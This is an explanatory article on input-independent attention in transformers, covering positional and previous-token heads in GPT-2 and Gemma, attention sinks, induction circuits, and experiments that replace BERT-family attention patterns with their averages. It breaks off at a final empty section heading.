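# Input-independent attention and what fixed routing means for interpreting transformers

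## How attention moves information, and what it means for a pattern not to depend on the input

Input-independent attention is a property of some attention heads in a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. An attention head copies information from some words of a text to others. The text can determine which words a head copies from, but many trained heads copy from nearly the same places whatever the words are, such as the previous word or the first word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out step by step how a trained network arrives at its output, are interested in these heads because a head that copies from the same places every time should be easier to understand. Engineers are interested in them because a model can store a fixed pattern instead of recomputing it for every text.

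### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The same token always gets the same starting vector. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors, and a final step turns them into a probability for every possible next token.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Its layers alternate between attention and a small network called an MLP layer. The MLP layer multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, sets every negative entry of the result to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Setting negatives to zero is a non-linear step. Doubling its input still doubles its output, but the output for the sum of two inputs is generally not the sum of their separate outputs. The MLP layer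 processes each token's vector separately, so only attention can move information from one token to another.

Attention and MLP layers both add their output to the token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. By the middle of the network, the vector at the word "bank" may also hold the information that "river" appeared two words earlier.

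### The attention formula and its two halves

A head multiplies each token's residual-stream vector by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, which gives a query, a key and a value for that token. With the queries of all tokens stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, and likewise for K and V, the head computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key. QKᵀ is a table of scores, one for each pair of tokens: the dot product of the reading token's query with the other token's key. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total of its row, so that every row becomes a set of positive weights with a sum of one. This table of weights is the attention pattern, and multiplying it by V gives each reading token a weighted average of the values. The division by √d keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with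 variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push softmax into a region where training hardly moves the weights.

A layer has several heads in parallel, eight in the original model. Vaswani and colleagues describe the layer as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix, W_O, and adding each result to the residual stream separately. Without that equivalence, studying one head's pattern alone would make little sense.

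The same rewriting separates where a head reads from what it writes. Where it reads depends on queries and keys, and therefore on the product of W_Q and W_K. What it writes depends on the product of W_O and W_V and on the token it read. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and they show the effect of the separation with an error that small models make. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in", and of "bay" after "keep … at". At either preposition, the head reads "keep". The preposition affects how strongly it reads "keep", but what it writes depends on "keep" alone, so it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

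An attention pattern alone therefore doesn't show how much each token contributes to a head's output. A weight of 0.9 on a value of size 0.1 moves less than a weight of 0.1 on a value of size 5. Some heads attend to a default token with a small value when nothing matches, so Elhage and colleagues often plot the weights scaled by the size of the values.

### How position enters

The formula does not include word order. In attention with no mask and no position information, shuffling the other tokens leaves a token's output unchanged, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains. Raschka (2026), in *Understanding Positional Embeddings in Modern LLMs*, shows why order matters with the example of a red fox that jumps over a gray one. Swapping the two colours changes which fox jumps, though the words are the same.

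Models supply the missing order in three main ways.

- *Learned position vectors.* GPT-2, a 2019 model that much interpretability research uses, adds a trained vector for each position to the token's starting vector before the first layer. Position then sits in the residual stream and reaches the values as well as the queries and keys.
- *Rotary encoding (RoPE).* Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so that the score for two tokens depends on their content and on the distance between them. Llama 3, DeepSeek-v3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 all use it, according to *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025), which objects that the method entangles the two kinds of information in one score.
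- *The causal mask.* Models that generate text from left to right set the score for every later token to minus infinity, which gives it a weight of zero. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, found that models with this mask and no position encoding at all remain competitive, and conjectured that the mask lets a model infer how many tokens precede each one.

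Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, note that because of the causal mask, attention weights do not depend purely on distance even when RoPE scores do. Softmax divides by a row total, and under the mask each row has one more entry than the row before. If all scores are equal, the first token gives itself a weight of 1, the second gives ½ to each of two tokens, and the third gives ⅓ to each of three. The effect is largest at the start of a text, where one more entry changes the total most.

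### A fixed pattern with changing values

For example, a head with a causal mask might have the same pattern on every three-token text. The first token attends only to itself, so its row of attention weights is (1). The second token's row is (0.5, 0.5), and the third's is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Each value in this example is a single number, to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Values | Output at token 1 | Output at token 2 | Output at token 3 |
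|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 10, 20, 30 | 10 | 15 | 23 |
| Text B | 40, 0, 10 | 40 | 20 | 13 |
| Values of A and B added | 50, 20, 40 | 50 | 35 | 36 |

The third token's output on text A is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 23, and on text B the same weights give 13. The routing is the same, but the outputs differ because each text supplies its own values. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, rely on this when they replace a head's computed pattern with a stored one, since the head still mixes the current text's values. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, make the same point about models in which every pattern is constant. Each word's representation still depends on the words around it, but the weights for combining them don't change with the text.

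The last line of the table shows that the output is linear in the values. Adding the values of the two texts adds their outputs, 23 + 13 = 36, and doubling all the values would double every output.

Ordinary attention is not linear in the residual-stream vectors. Suppose a token attends to two tokens with scores of 0 and 1 and values of 10 and 20. Softmax gives weights of about 0.27 and 0.73, so the output is 17.3. If every residual-stream vector doubles, ignoring the normalisation that real models apply before each layer, the values double to 20 and 40. The query and keys also double, so the scores quadruple to 0 and 4, and the weights become about 0.02 and 0.98. The output is then 39.6, whereas a linear head would give 34.6.

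A fixed attention pattern guarantees only that a head's output is linear in the values. In a model with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, the values come straight from the tokens, so Elhage and colleagues can say that the model's output scores are a linear function of the tokens when the patterns are held constant. In a deeper model, the values have usually passed through MLP layers first, so they are already a non-linear function of the text, even though the head treats them linearly.

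### Four claims behind the word "fixed"

Researchers who call a head's attention fixed may be claiming any of the following:

1. The pattern is the same on all inputs of a given length.
2. The pattern depends only on position.
3. The average pattern can replace the real one without much loss.
4. An analyst computed the pattern on one prompt and then held it constant.

If a head always attends to a sentence's first verb, its pattern depends on content but not on distance. Every token after the verb attends to it, near or far, but which token is the first verb depends on the words. It is the third word in "The dog chased the cat" and the fifth in "Yesterday the old dog chased the cat". If a researcher tests the head only on sentences built like the shorter one, such as "The nurse thanked the driver", the pattern will be identical every time and will look just like the pattern of a head that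 always attends to position three.

| Head | Same pattern on all test texts | Depends only on position | Average can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the token just before | Yes | Yes | Yes, exactly |
| Reads the first verb, tested on one sentence template | Yes | No | Yes, within the template |
| Reads the first verb, tested on varied text | No | No | Only if later layers hardly use its output |

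Real attention heads, like invented ones, can show the same pattern across inputs without depending only on position. In many models, every text opens with a special start token that draws heavy attention from all the other tokens, which is called an attention sink. Because the start token always comes first in ordinary texts, this pattern looks purely positional. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start token to position 8 in a Llama and a Mistral model, it still drew strong attention. When they put a random uncommon word at the front instead, the sink largely disappeared. Only an unusual input could reveal that the heads were responding to a particular token, so the strength of a claim that a pattern is the same on all inputs depends on the range of texts tested.

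Whether a pattern counts as input-independent also depends on how variation is measured. Li and colleagues rank heads by the squared distance between their patterns and their average pattern over a sample of texts, and they caution that this score also reflects how concentrated a head's attention is. A head with diffuse attention scores as stable almost regardless of how its pattern changes. If one head puts all its weight on a single token in one text and on a different token in the next, the squared distance between the two rows is 2. If another head spreads its weight evenly over 500 of 1,000 tokens in one text and over the other 500 in the next, the squared distance is only 0.004, even though it too has switched to entirely different tokens.

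Saying that a head's attention pattern can be replaced by its average is a claim about the effects of the replacement, so it must specify a task and a tolerance. A head may vary a great deal and still be replaceable because nothing downstream uses its output. The average may even be a pattern that the head never produces. For example, if a head attends to the first verb, and that verb is the third token in half the texts and the fifth in the other half, the average row for a later token puts 0.5 on each position. A more serious problem for inferring function from stability is that a head can look nearly constant and still matter. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and read what followed it. Elhage and colleagues report that when there is no earlier occurrence, these heads attend to the first token and do nothing. On text with few repetitions, such a head would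 look almost constant, and its average would mostly reflect attention to the first token. Replacing its pattern with that average would change little on most tokens but remove the head's whole function on the few that repeat. Li and colleagues note that their own score measures how well an average reproduces a head's pattern, not how important the head is.

An analyst can freeze any head's pattern for one prompt, even if that pattern is completely different on the next text. Elhage and colleagues describe this as running the model twice, collecting the patterns on the first run and imposing them on the second. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use the technique on larger models and also hold the normalisation factors constant, so that they can trace the influence of one internal feature on another by addition. They acknowledge that the result records which information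 flowed between tokens "but not why the model moved that information". This linearity comes from the analyst's procedure and is not evidence that the model's routing does not depend on the text.

### Two expectations about what fixed routing buys

Fixed routing should make a circuit easier to interpret because it removes a source of non-linearity, and the arithmetic gives some support for this. When the attention patterns are constant, a head reduces to a table of weights and a matrix, so an analyst can multiply matrices along a path through the network to see what the path does. If the patterns also depend only on position, one description covers every text. Elhage and colleagues note that heads which each read at one fixed distance add up to a convolution, the operation used in image-recognition networks, which researchers had already had some success interpreting.

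A linear computation can still be hard to interpret. In a one-layer model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the full table of what a single head writes has roughly 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues conclude that no algorithmic mystery remains in such a model, but that it still contains far too much for anyone to hold in mind.

The rival expectation is that a fixed pattern shows only that the text-dependent work happens somewhere else. The text still has to affect the output, and if it doesn't do so through this head's routing, it must do so through the values, the MLP layers or the routing of other heads. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they stay non-linear however many attention patterns are frozen. The routing that an analyst sets aside may also be the interesting part. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*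 (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method of *Circuit Tracing* because, for many prompts, the reason a head attended where it did was the crux of the computation.

The two expectations agree on the mathematics but differ on how much of the difficulty of understanding a transformer lies in its routing, which can vary by model and task. Examining the values that a fixed head reads can help show how much. If the value at "bank" contains little information beyond the word itself, then a head that always reads the previous token is close to a lookup table, and its pattern explains most of what it does. If the value already indicates a riverbank, then an earlier part of the network has determined which kind of bank it is, and the fixed pattern explains only how that information moves.

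## How heads come to follow position in GPT-2 and Gemma

Researchers first described heads that follow position in 2019, in models that process a whole sentence at once and can therefore attend to the next word as well as the previous one. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied the encoder of translation models, which reads the source sentence, and found that its most important heads had consistent roles, such as attending to a neighbouring word. They could remove 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-Russian model and lose only 0.15 BLEU, a translation-quality score out of 100. The heads with specialised roles, including those that followed position, were the last to go, so a head with a predictable pattern can still be useful.

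Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found similar heads in BERT, a model that Google trained to fill in missing words. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separator token, which marks the end of each segment of text. Clark and colleagues concluded that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing. Heads with a specific function attended to it when that function did not apply, and changing the attention to it hardly affected BERT's output. Separators also gave more than 90% of their own attention to separators, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that they collect information from across their segment.

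### A previous-token head in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. An analysis posted in August 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, averaged each head's attention at every distance. In 69 of the 144 heads, the previous token received more attention on average than a token at any other distance. For most of these heads, this is only a tendency. In the clearest case, head 11 of layer 4 (counting layers from 0), the distance with the second-highest average received 1% as much attention as the previous token, compared with 33% in head 2 of layer 2.

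The main previous-token heads in GPT-2 don't seem to need a distinct position vector for each token. GPT-2 has 1,024 learned position vectors, which lie along a spiral (*GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*). A head could use these vectors to look up the previous token if, for example, the query at position 50 matched the vector for position 49. The Alignment Forum analysis tested this by averaging the position vectors in blocks of ten, so that ten neighbouring tokens shared one vector. The main previous-token heads kept nearly the same patterns, and the model could still repeat two words in the right order with over 99% confidence. Performance broke down only with blocks of about 50 to 100.

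The finer position information comes from the causal mask. According to the analysis, the early previous-token heads work as follows:

1. Some heads in the first layers spread their attention roughly evenly over all earlier tokens. Token 10 averages over ten tokens and token 11 over eleven, so what these heads write changes gradually with position.
2. A later head, such as head 2 of layer 2, uses this signal to give higher scores to tokens further along in the text.
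3. The mask removes all future tokens, which leaves the current token with the highest score.
4. The head also lowers the score of any token whose vector resembles that of the reading token. This rules out the current token, and the previous one wins.

An invented example shows the effect for the fifth token of a six-token text.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (reading) | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
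| Score from position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| After the penalty for resembling token 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| After the mask | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | −∞ |
| Attention weight | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0 |

The runner-up here receives 37% as much attention as the previous token, which is close to the 33% in the real head.

The causal mask can supply a position signal even without training. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* tested untrained models with no position vectors, checking whether the nearer of two tokens to a given token also had the more similar vector. It did about half the time before the first attention layer, as expected by chance, and at least 97% of the time after it.

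Head 11 of layer 4 has a much cleaner pattern because it combines the outputs of several of the messier earlier heads. It raises the score of the previous token directly. Averaging the position signal in blocks of ten just before layer 2 destroyed the pattern of head 2 in that layer, but the same averaging before layer 4 had little effect on head 11. Preventing every fifth token from attending to the previous token in layers 0 to 3 disrupted head 11, even though the original position vectors were intact.

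This evidence consists largely of plots from a few prompts in one small model. It also shows that the head has trouble finding the previous token when the same word occurs twice in a row, because the penalty in step 4 then applies to that token too. So the head produces its pattern partly by comparing content, although the pattern looks purely positional on ordinary text.

### How rotation favours a fixed distance in Gemma

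Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, uses RoPE instead of position vectors. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024) explains how RoPE lets a head read at a fixed distance. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates each arrow at its own speed. Each head in Gemma 7B has 128 pairs. The fastest turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

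Suppose every token has the same query arrow ψ, and every key is the same arrow with a head start of one turn, g. At position i the query has turned by i·g, and at position j the key has turned by j·g plus the head start. The score is the dot product of the two arrows:

score(i, j) = ‖ψ‖² cos((i − j − 1) g)

The score is highest when j is the token just before i, because the angle is then zero. A head start of r turns would favour the token r places back. Longer arrows increase the gaps between scores, and long enough arrows bring the softmax weight on the favoured token as close to 1 as desired.

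Only the fast pairs are useful for this. With a turn of 1 radian per token, the cosine is 1 at the favoured token and 0.54 at the tokens on either side. With a turn of 1/10,000 of a radian, the neighbours' cosine is 0.999999995, too close to 1 to distinguish them from the favoured token. But a single fast pair has turned almost a full circle six tokens away from the favoured one, and its cosine is back up to 0.96. The next two pairs turn by 0.93 and 0.87 radians per token, so their cosines at that distance are 0.77 and 0.46. Adding several fast pairs therefore leaves one clear peak.

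Barbero and colleagues compared this construction with the trained model by measuring the length of the arrows at each speed on ten Shakespeare quotations. Most of the length was in the slow pairs, which are barely affected by distance and which the researchers suspect carry meaning. Two heads in the first layer had unusually long arrows in the fast pairs, one attending to the current token and the other to the previous token. The learned queries and keys of such heads closely resembled the construction, and Llama 3.1 8B had similar patterns.

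Barbero and colleagues also prove that a single head without any position encoding cannot learn such a pattern. If a text consists of a start token and then the same word twice, the two copies have identical keys, so neither can receive more than half of the attention. The proof covers only a single head, so it does not rule out GPT-2's method, in which later heads use what earlier layers have written. Gemma has a previous-token head in its first layer, where it cannot rely on earlier layers.

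The construction assumes that all tokens produce the same query and the same key, although their residual-stream vectors differ. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues explain how real heads come close to this in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026). They searched Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for heads whose attention forms a diagonal line, or slash, in the table of weights. In these heads, either the queries or the keys pointed in almost the same direction before rotation, with over 90% of their squared size along a single direction on average. The residual-stream vectors varied far more. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, the token vectors share a common component, and the heads' query and key matrices mostly pick out that component. Qwen adds a fixed vector to every query and key, and this vector dominates the rest.

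When the content of queries and keys barely varies, the attention score depends almost entirely on distance. Cheng and colleagues confirmed this with 500 prompts of 6,000 random tokens each. Most of the heads kept at least half of their usual attention at the favoured distance, and many put more there than they did with real text. Switching off the rotation for a few pairs weakened the slash most when the pairs were fast and least when they were slow.

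Testing on random tokens helps rule out heads that only seem to follow position because the test sentences are similar. A head that attends to verbs, for example, would fail the test. But a head counted as slash-dominant if it put as little as 10% of its attention, on average, at one distance, so the rest could still depend on the text. The result explains where the slash comes from, but it does not establish that an analyst could replace the head's whole pattern with a fixed one.

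### Attention sinks and heads that rest

A pattern can also look fixed because the head is producing almost no output. Softmax makes the weights in each row sum to one, so the head can't give every token zero weight, but it can put most of the weight on a token whose value is close to zero. If it puts 0.95 on such a token and spreads 0.05 over values no larger than 10, its output is at most about 0.5. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes sinks this way and points out that the same head can be inactive for some tokens and active for others.

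Under some conditions, a head must form a sink. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) proves that a sink is the only way to switch a head fully off in an optimal transformer, under mild assumptions about the geometry of the token vectors. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs sinks for a task in which the model must act only after a trigger. Attention that uses ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, does not need sinks for this task because its weights do not have to sum to one.

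One head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, as at the "m" in "I'm", and otherwise attends to the start token. Barbero and colleagues found that the head uses fast pairs to detect an apostrophe in the previous position, and they believe that a band of slow pairs directs it to the start token when there is none. On text without apostrophes, its attention pattern would be constant.

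Other heads switch on for a whole type of text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to many different tokens in computer code but concentrates on the first token in Wikipedia articles. A researcher who measured it only on Wikipedia would correctly conclude that it has a fixed pattern and little effect there, but that conclusion wouldn't hold for code. The paper also found that, in a small model trained on an artificial task, an MLP layer handled the ordinary predictions while the head was inactive.

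The value at a sink is often as constant as the attention to it. Under the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends only on which token it is. If every text begins with the same start token, a head that attends to it gets the same vector every time. Ruscio and colleagues compared each head's outputs across texts in Llama-3.2-1B and found an average cosine similarity of 0.66 for the 10% of heads that attend most to the sink, and 0.14 for the 10% that attend least. Qwen-2.5-3B has no automatic start token, and its sink carries some information. In one head, the identity of the first word explained 91% of the variation along the output's main direction.

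A resting head and a previous-token head can therefore have equally stable attention patterns, even though the resting head adds nearly the same vector, or nearly nothing, to each token and the previous-token head delivers a different value to almost every token. An analyst has to look at the values to tell them apart. A score based on attention to the first token can't identify every inactive head, so *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) used several scoring functions, which picked out different sets of heads.

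### How a positional head feeds an induction head

The values delivered by a previous-token head can determine where another head reads. The standard example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues described in small models and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) examined further. It continues a text of the form A B … A with B, in two steps:

1. A previous-token head at B reads A, and writes into B's residual stream that A came before it. It does the same at every other token.
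2. At the second A, an induction head forms a query for tokens that came after an A. The key at B now matches, so the head reads B and raises the probability of B as the next token.

Two short texts show how the routing differs between these heads.

| Text | Previous-token head: tokens 2, 3 and 4 read | Induction head: token 4 reads |
|---|---|---|
| A B C A | Tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Token 2, which is B |
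| C A B A | Tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Token 3, which is B |

The previous-token head has the same pattern in both texts. The induction head attends to a different position in each because the previous-token head has written different information at each token. An analyst could store the previous-token head's pattern once, but would need to know the text to predict the induction head's pattern.

The Alignment Forum analysis tested this link in GPT-2 small. When the model was repeating the string "ninja turtle pirate", it gave "turtle" a probability of 99% after "ninja". The analysis then changed the attention pattern of head 11 in layer 4 so that the head would mark "pirate" instead of "turtle" as the word after "ninja", and doubled the head's output. The model now gave "pirate" 65% and "turtle" 26%, which shows that the head has a causal role in copying. Without the doubling, little changed, perhaps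 because other previous-token heads were still supplying the correct information.

### One positional first layer, two different computations

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, show that the same kind of positional head can also support a circuit that does no content matching. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence followed one of K random tables, which gave the probability of each next symbol given the current one. The network had to predict the next symbol without being told which table the sequence followed.

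Early in training, the first attention layer averaged almost evenly over the sequence. This gave the network the frequency of each symbol, which an MLP layer turned into a prediction. When the network was trained on more than about 94 tables, the first layer later switched to reading the previous symbol, and the second layer became an induction head, which found earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averaged the symbols that had followed them. This method works for tables the network has never seen.

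With fewer tables, the network memorised them. The first layer again came to read the previous symbol, but the second layer spread its attention over the whole sequence. Gibson and colleagues summarise the circuit in two formulas:

φₙ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

prediction = ψ(sₙ, φₙ)

Here sᵢ is the symbol at position i. The first attention and MLP layers turn each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector, λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors into φₙ, which identifies the table, and the second MLP layer, ψ, combines φₙ with the current symbol to make the prediction. When the researchers took φ from a sequence that followed one table and inserted it into a sequence that followed another, the network predicted according to the first table.

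The MLP layers are needed here because λ must be non-linear. The sequences ABABABAB and AABBAABB both contain four of each symbol, but their neighbouring pairs differ. If λ only added a vector for the first symbol of a pair to a vector for the second, its average would depend only on how often each symbol occurs, apart from small effects at the ends, and the network could hardly distinguish the two sequences. Both attention layers in this circuit have nearly fixed routing, and the MLP layers recognise the table and apply it. These are tiny networks on artificial data, but they are a clear case where knowing the attention patterns leaves most of the computation unexplained.

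Gibson and colleagues also trace how the previous-symbol head arises in a simplified attention-only model. At the start of training, both layers attend evenly to everything. Averaged over many random tables, the next symbol is slightly more likely than chance to repeat the one just before the current symbol. This gives training a weak push towards reading the previous symbol. A separate statistical bias pushes the second layer towards matching content. Both tendencies grow slowly until softmax amplifies them, and the loss then drops suddenly. To test this account, the researchers removed the first bias by replacing the second-to-last symbol with a random draw. As their theory predicted, attention to the previous symbol then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly, because it now depended on the growth of the second layer.

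### Why a share of variance cannot show learned routing

Instead of examining heads one by one, we can measure how much of the variation in a model's attention is explained by position overall. If the absolute position of the reading token explained a quarter of the variance in the logarithm of a trained model's attention weights, that would not show that the model had learned positional routing, because an untrained copy might give the same figure.

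The causal mask can produce such a result without any learning. The logarithm of an attention weight is the score minus the logarithm of the row total:

log aᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − log Zᵢ

Because each row has one more entry than the last, Zᵢ tends to grow with i. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) calculates that the scores in an untrained model with typical initial settings have a variance of only about 0.008. The weights in row i are therefore all close to 1/i, so the reading token's position explains nearly all of the variance in the weights.

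Larger random scores reduce that share. In a long text, if every pair of tokens counts equally, the logarithm of i has a variance of about 0.25. Random scores with a variance of 0.75 would then reduce the share to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75), or a quarter. The 0.75 is invented and far above the 0.008 for typical settings, but the example shows that a moderate share can also arise without training.

Even if a trained and an untrained model gave the same figure, the trained model could still have learned positional routing. Gemma's previous-token head is a clear example of such routing, but it follows distance. When the reading token is at position 500, the head's weight is close to 1 on token 499 and close to 0 on token 20, so the reading token's position alone does not predict a given weight.

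Ruscio and colleagues avoid part of this problem by fitting a separate value for every distance before measuring how much absolute position adds. In the most affected head, it adds 5 percentage points of explained variance in Llama, 11 in Qwen and 24 in Mistral. Removing the causal mask cuts the effect to between 9% and 35% of its original size. In Llama, the original effect is about as large on random tokens as on real text. These measurements separate the mask's contribution from what the residual stream carries, but they come from trained models only. To show that training created positional routing, a study would need to compare how strongly attention depends on distance before and after training.

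## Replacing attention with its average in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa

Hassid and colleagues tested how much BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, rely on attention patterns that change with the text. All three are encoders, so their tokens can attend in both directions. The researchers replaced each head's pattern in the trained models with its average over many texts, a method they call PAPA, and measured how well the models still performed.

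Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, had already tried a cruder replacement. They took a BERT-large model trained to answer questions about a passage and sorted its 384 heads into four types. They made every head of one type attend equally to all tokens, without retraining the model. In a separate test, they removed the same heads. The unmodified model's accuracy was 82.9%.

| Heads mainly attend to | Share of heads | Accuracy with uniform patterns | Accuracy with heads removed |
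|---|---|---|---|
| Many distant tokens | 26% | 74.7% | 79.9% |
| Special tokens and punctuation | 13% | 53.2% | 81.4% |
| A mixture of these two | 34% | 9.1% | 73.3% |
| Nearby tokens | 26% | 1.3% | 4.6% |

Giving heads a uniform attention pattern did more damage than removing them, for every type of head. The difference is largest for the mixed heads, but it is easier to explain for the heads that attend to special tokens and punctuation. Many of these probably contribute little, so removing them does little damage, but a uniform pattern makes them add a blend of the whole passage to every token. The choice of fixed pattern therefore matters a great deal. For example, a uniform pattern destroys the function of a previous-token head, which the head's own average would preserve.

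### How PAPA builds and assigns the fixed patterns

For each head, PAPA averages the attention patterns A₁, A₂, … that the head produces on N texts:

C = (1/N) Σ Aᵢ

The method averages each entry of the table separately. If a token gives three other tokens weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in one text and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in another, its average row is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The texts need no labels, and Hassid and colleagues used the training texts of each task they tested.

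The researchers add padding tokens to shorter texts so that all inputs have the same length. PAPA sets the fixed weights on padding to zero and rescales each row so that it still sums to one. Many heads attend to the separator token, but its position normally depends on the length of the text, so an average would spread the separator's weight over positions that usually hold ordinary words. The researchers therefore always put the final separator in the last position, after the padding. In tasks with two sentences, they put the other separator in the middle. The results depend partly on this arrangement, because it turns attention to a particular token into attention to a particular position, which an average can reproduce.

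To choose which heads to fix when some keep their real patterns, PAPA first mixes the two patterns in every head:

B = λA + (1 − λ)C

Each head has its own λ, which starts at 0.5 and changes during training on the task. PAPA then fixes the heads with the lowest λ, and the researchers run the experiment itself without the mixing. On MNLI, fixing the lowest-λ heads first worked better than fixing heads in random order or fixing layers from either end of the network, and starting with the highest-λ heads worked worst.

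Hassid and colleagues interpret a low λ as a sign that a head depends less on input-dependent attention for the task. A low λ does not show that the head's pattern is stable. A small change in λ changes B in proportion to A − C, the difference between the head's pattern and its average. If the pattern always equals its average, this difference is zero, so λ has no effect on the model and stays near 0.5. A λ well below 0.5 instead indicates that the head's pattern varies, but the variation is useless or harmful for the task.

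### Six tasks and a small classifier

The researchers kept the models' own weights frozen and trained only a small classifier on top, because retraining the whole model would have changed what they wanted to measure. The classifier takes a learned weighted average of the token vectors in each layer, joins the averages from all layers, and passes them through a small network. For tasks that label individual words, it skips the averaging and uses each token's own vectors from all layers.

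The first four of the six tasks come from *GLUE* (2018), a collection of English language-understanding tests:

- CoLA: is a sentence grammatical?
- SST-2: is a film review positive or negative?
- MRPC: do two sentences mean the same thing?
- MNLI: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither?
- Entity recognition: which words name people, places, organisations and so on?
- Part-of-speech tagging: which words are nouns, verbs and so on?

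Hassid and colleagues tested a base version of each model, with 144 heads, and a large version, with 384. They ran every experiment with three random seeds.

Fixing half of the heads caused little or no loss in almost every case, and BERT-base and DeBERTa-large sometimes improved. This is evidence that many heads do not need to respond to the text, at least for one task at a time, although the heads that were not fixed could still respond to it. Fixing every head lowered scores by an average of 8% relative to the original models.

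The largest loss the paper reports, 20%, seems to be in points, because RoBERTa-base falls from 0.47 to 0.31 on CoLA, a loss of 16 points but 34% of its original score.

### Large differences between tasks

The 8% average combines tasks on which fixed patterns work almost perfectly with tasks on which they lose most of the benefit of attention. To see this, we need to know how well the model does without attention. Hassid and colleagues measured this with a pattern of zeros, which removes every head's contribution. They also tested an identity pattern, in which each token attends only to itself, and a Toeplitz pattern, in which the weight on a token depends only on its distance, decreasing in the proportions 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

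The table gives their results for RoBERTa-base. The last column shows what percentage of the benefit of real attention over zero attention remains with average patterns. For CoLA, this is (0.31 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09), or 58%.

| Task | Real | Average | Toeplitz | Identity | Zero | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 58% |
| SST-2 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 64% |
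| MRPC | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 40% |
| MNLI | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Entity recognition | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 100% |

The MNLI score falls by only 12%, but that drop is three quarters of what attention contributed. The MRPC figure is rough because the scores are so close together, and even 0.82 is a weak score on that task. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT model on MRPC from random weights, without pretraining, and it scored 0.81. A model can get that score by calling every pair a paraphrase, since about 68% of the pairs are.

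Entity recognition shows most clearly what a fixed pattern can do. Whether "Washington" is a person or a place often depends on the neighbouring words, as in "in Washington" and "Washington said", and a head that always attends to a neighbouring word can supply this information. MNLI requires comparing two sentences, and a fixed pattern cannot connect the words to compare because their positions differ in every pair. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) found in *Out of Order* that models trained on sentence-pair tasks use some heads to connect similar words in the two sentences, wherever those words are.

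### What the average patterns contain

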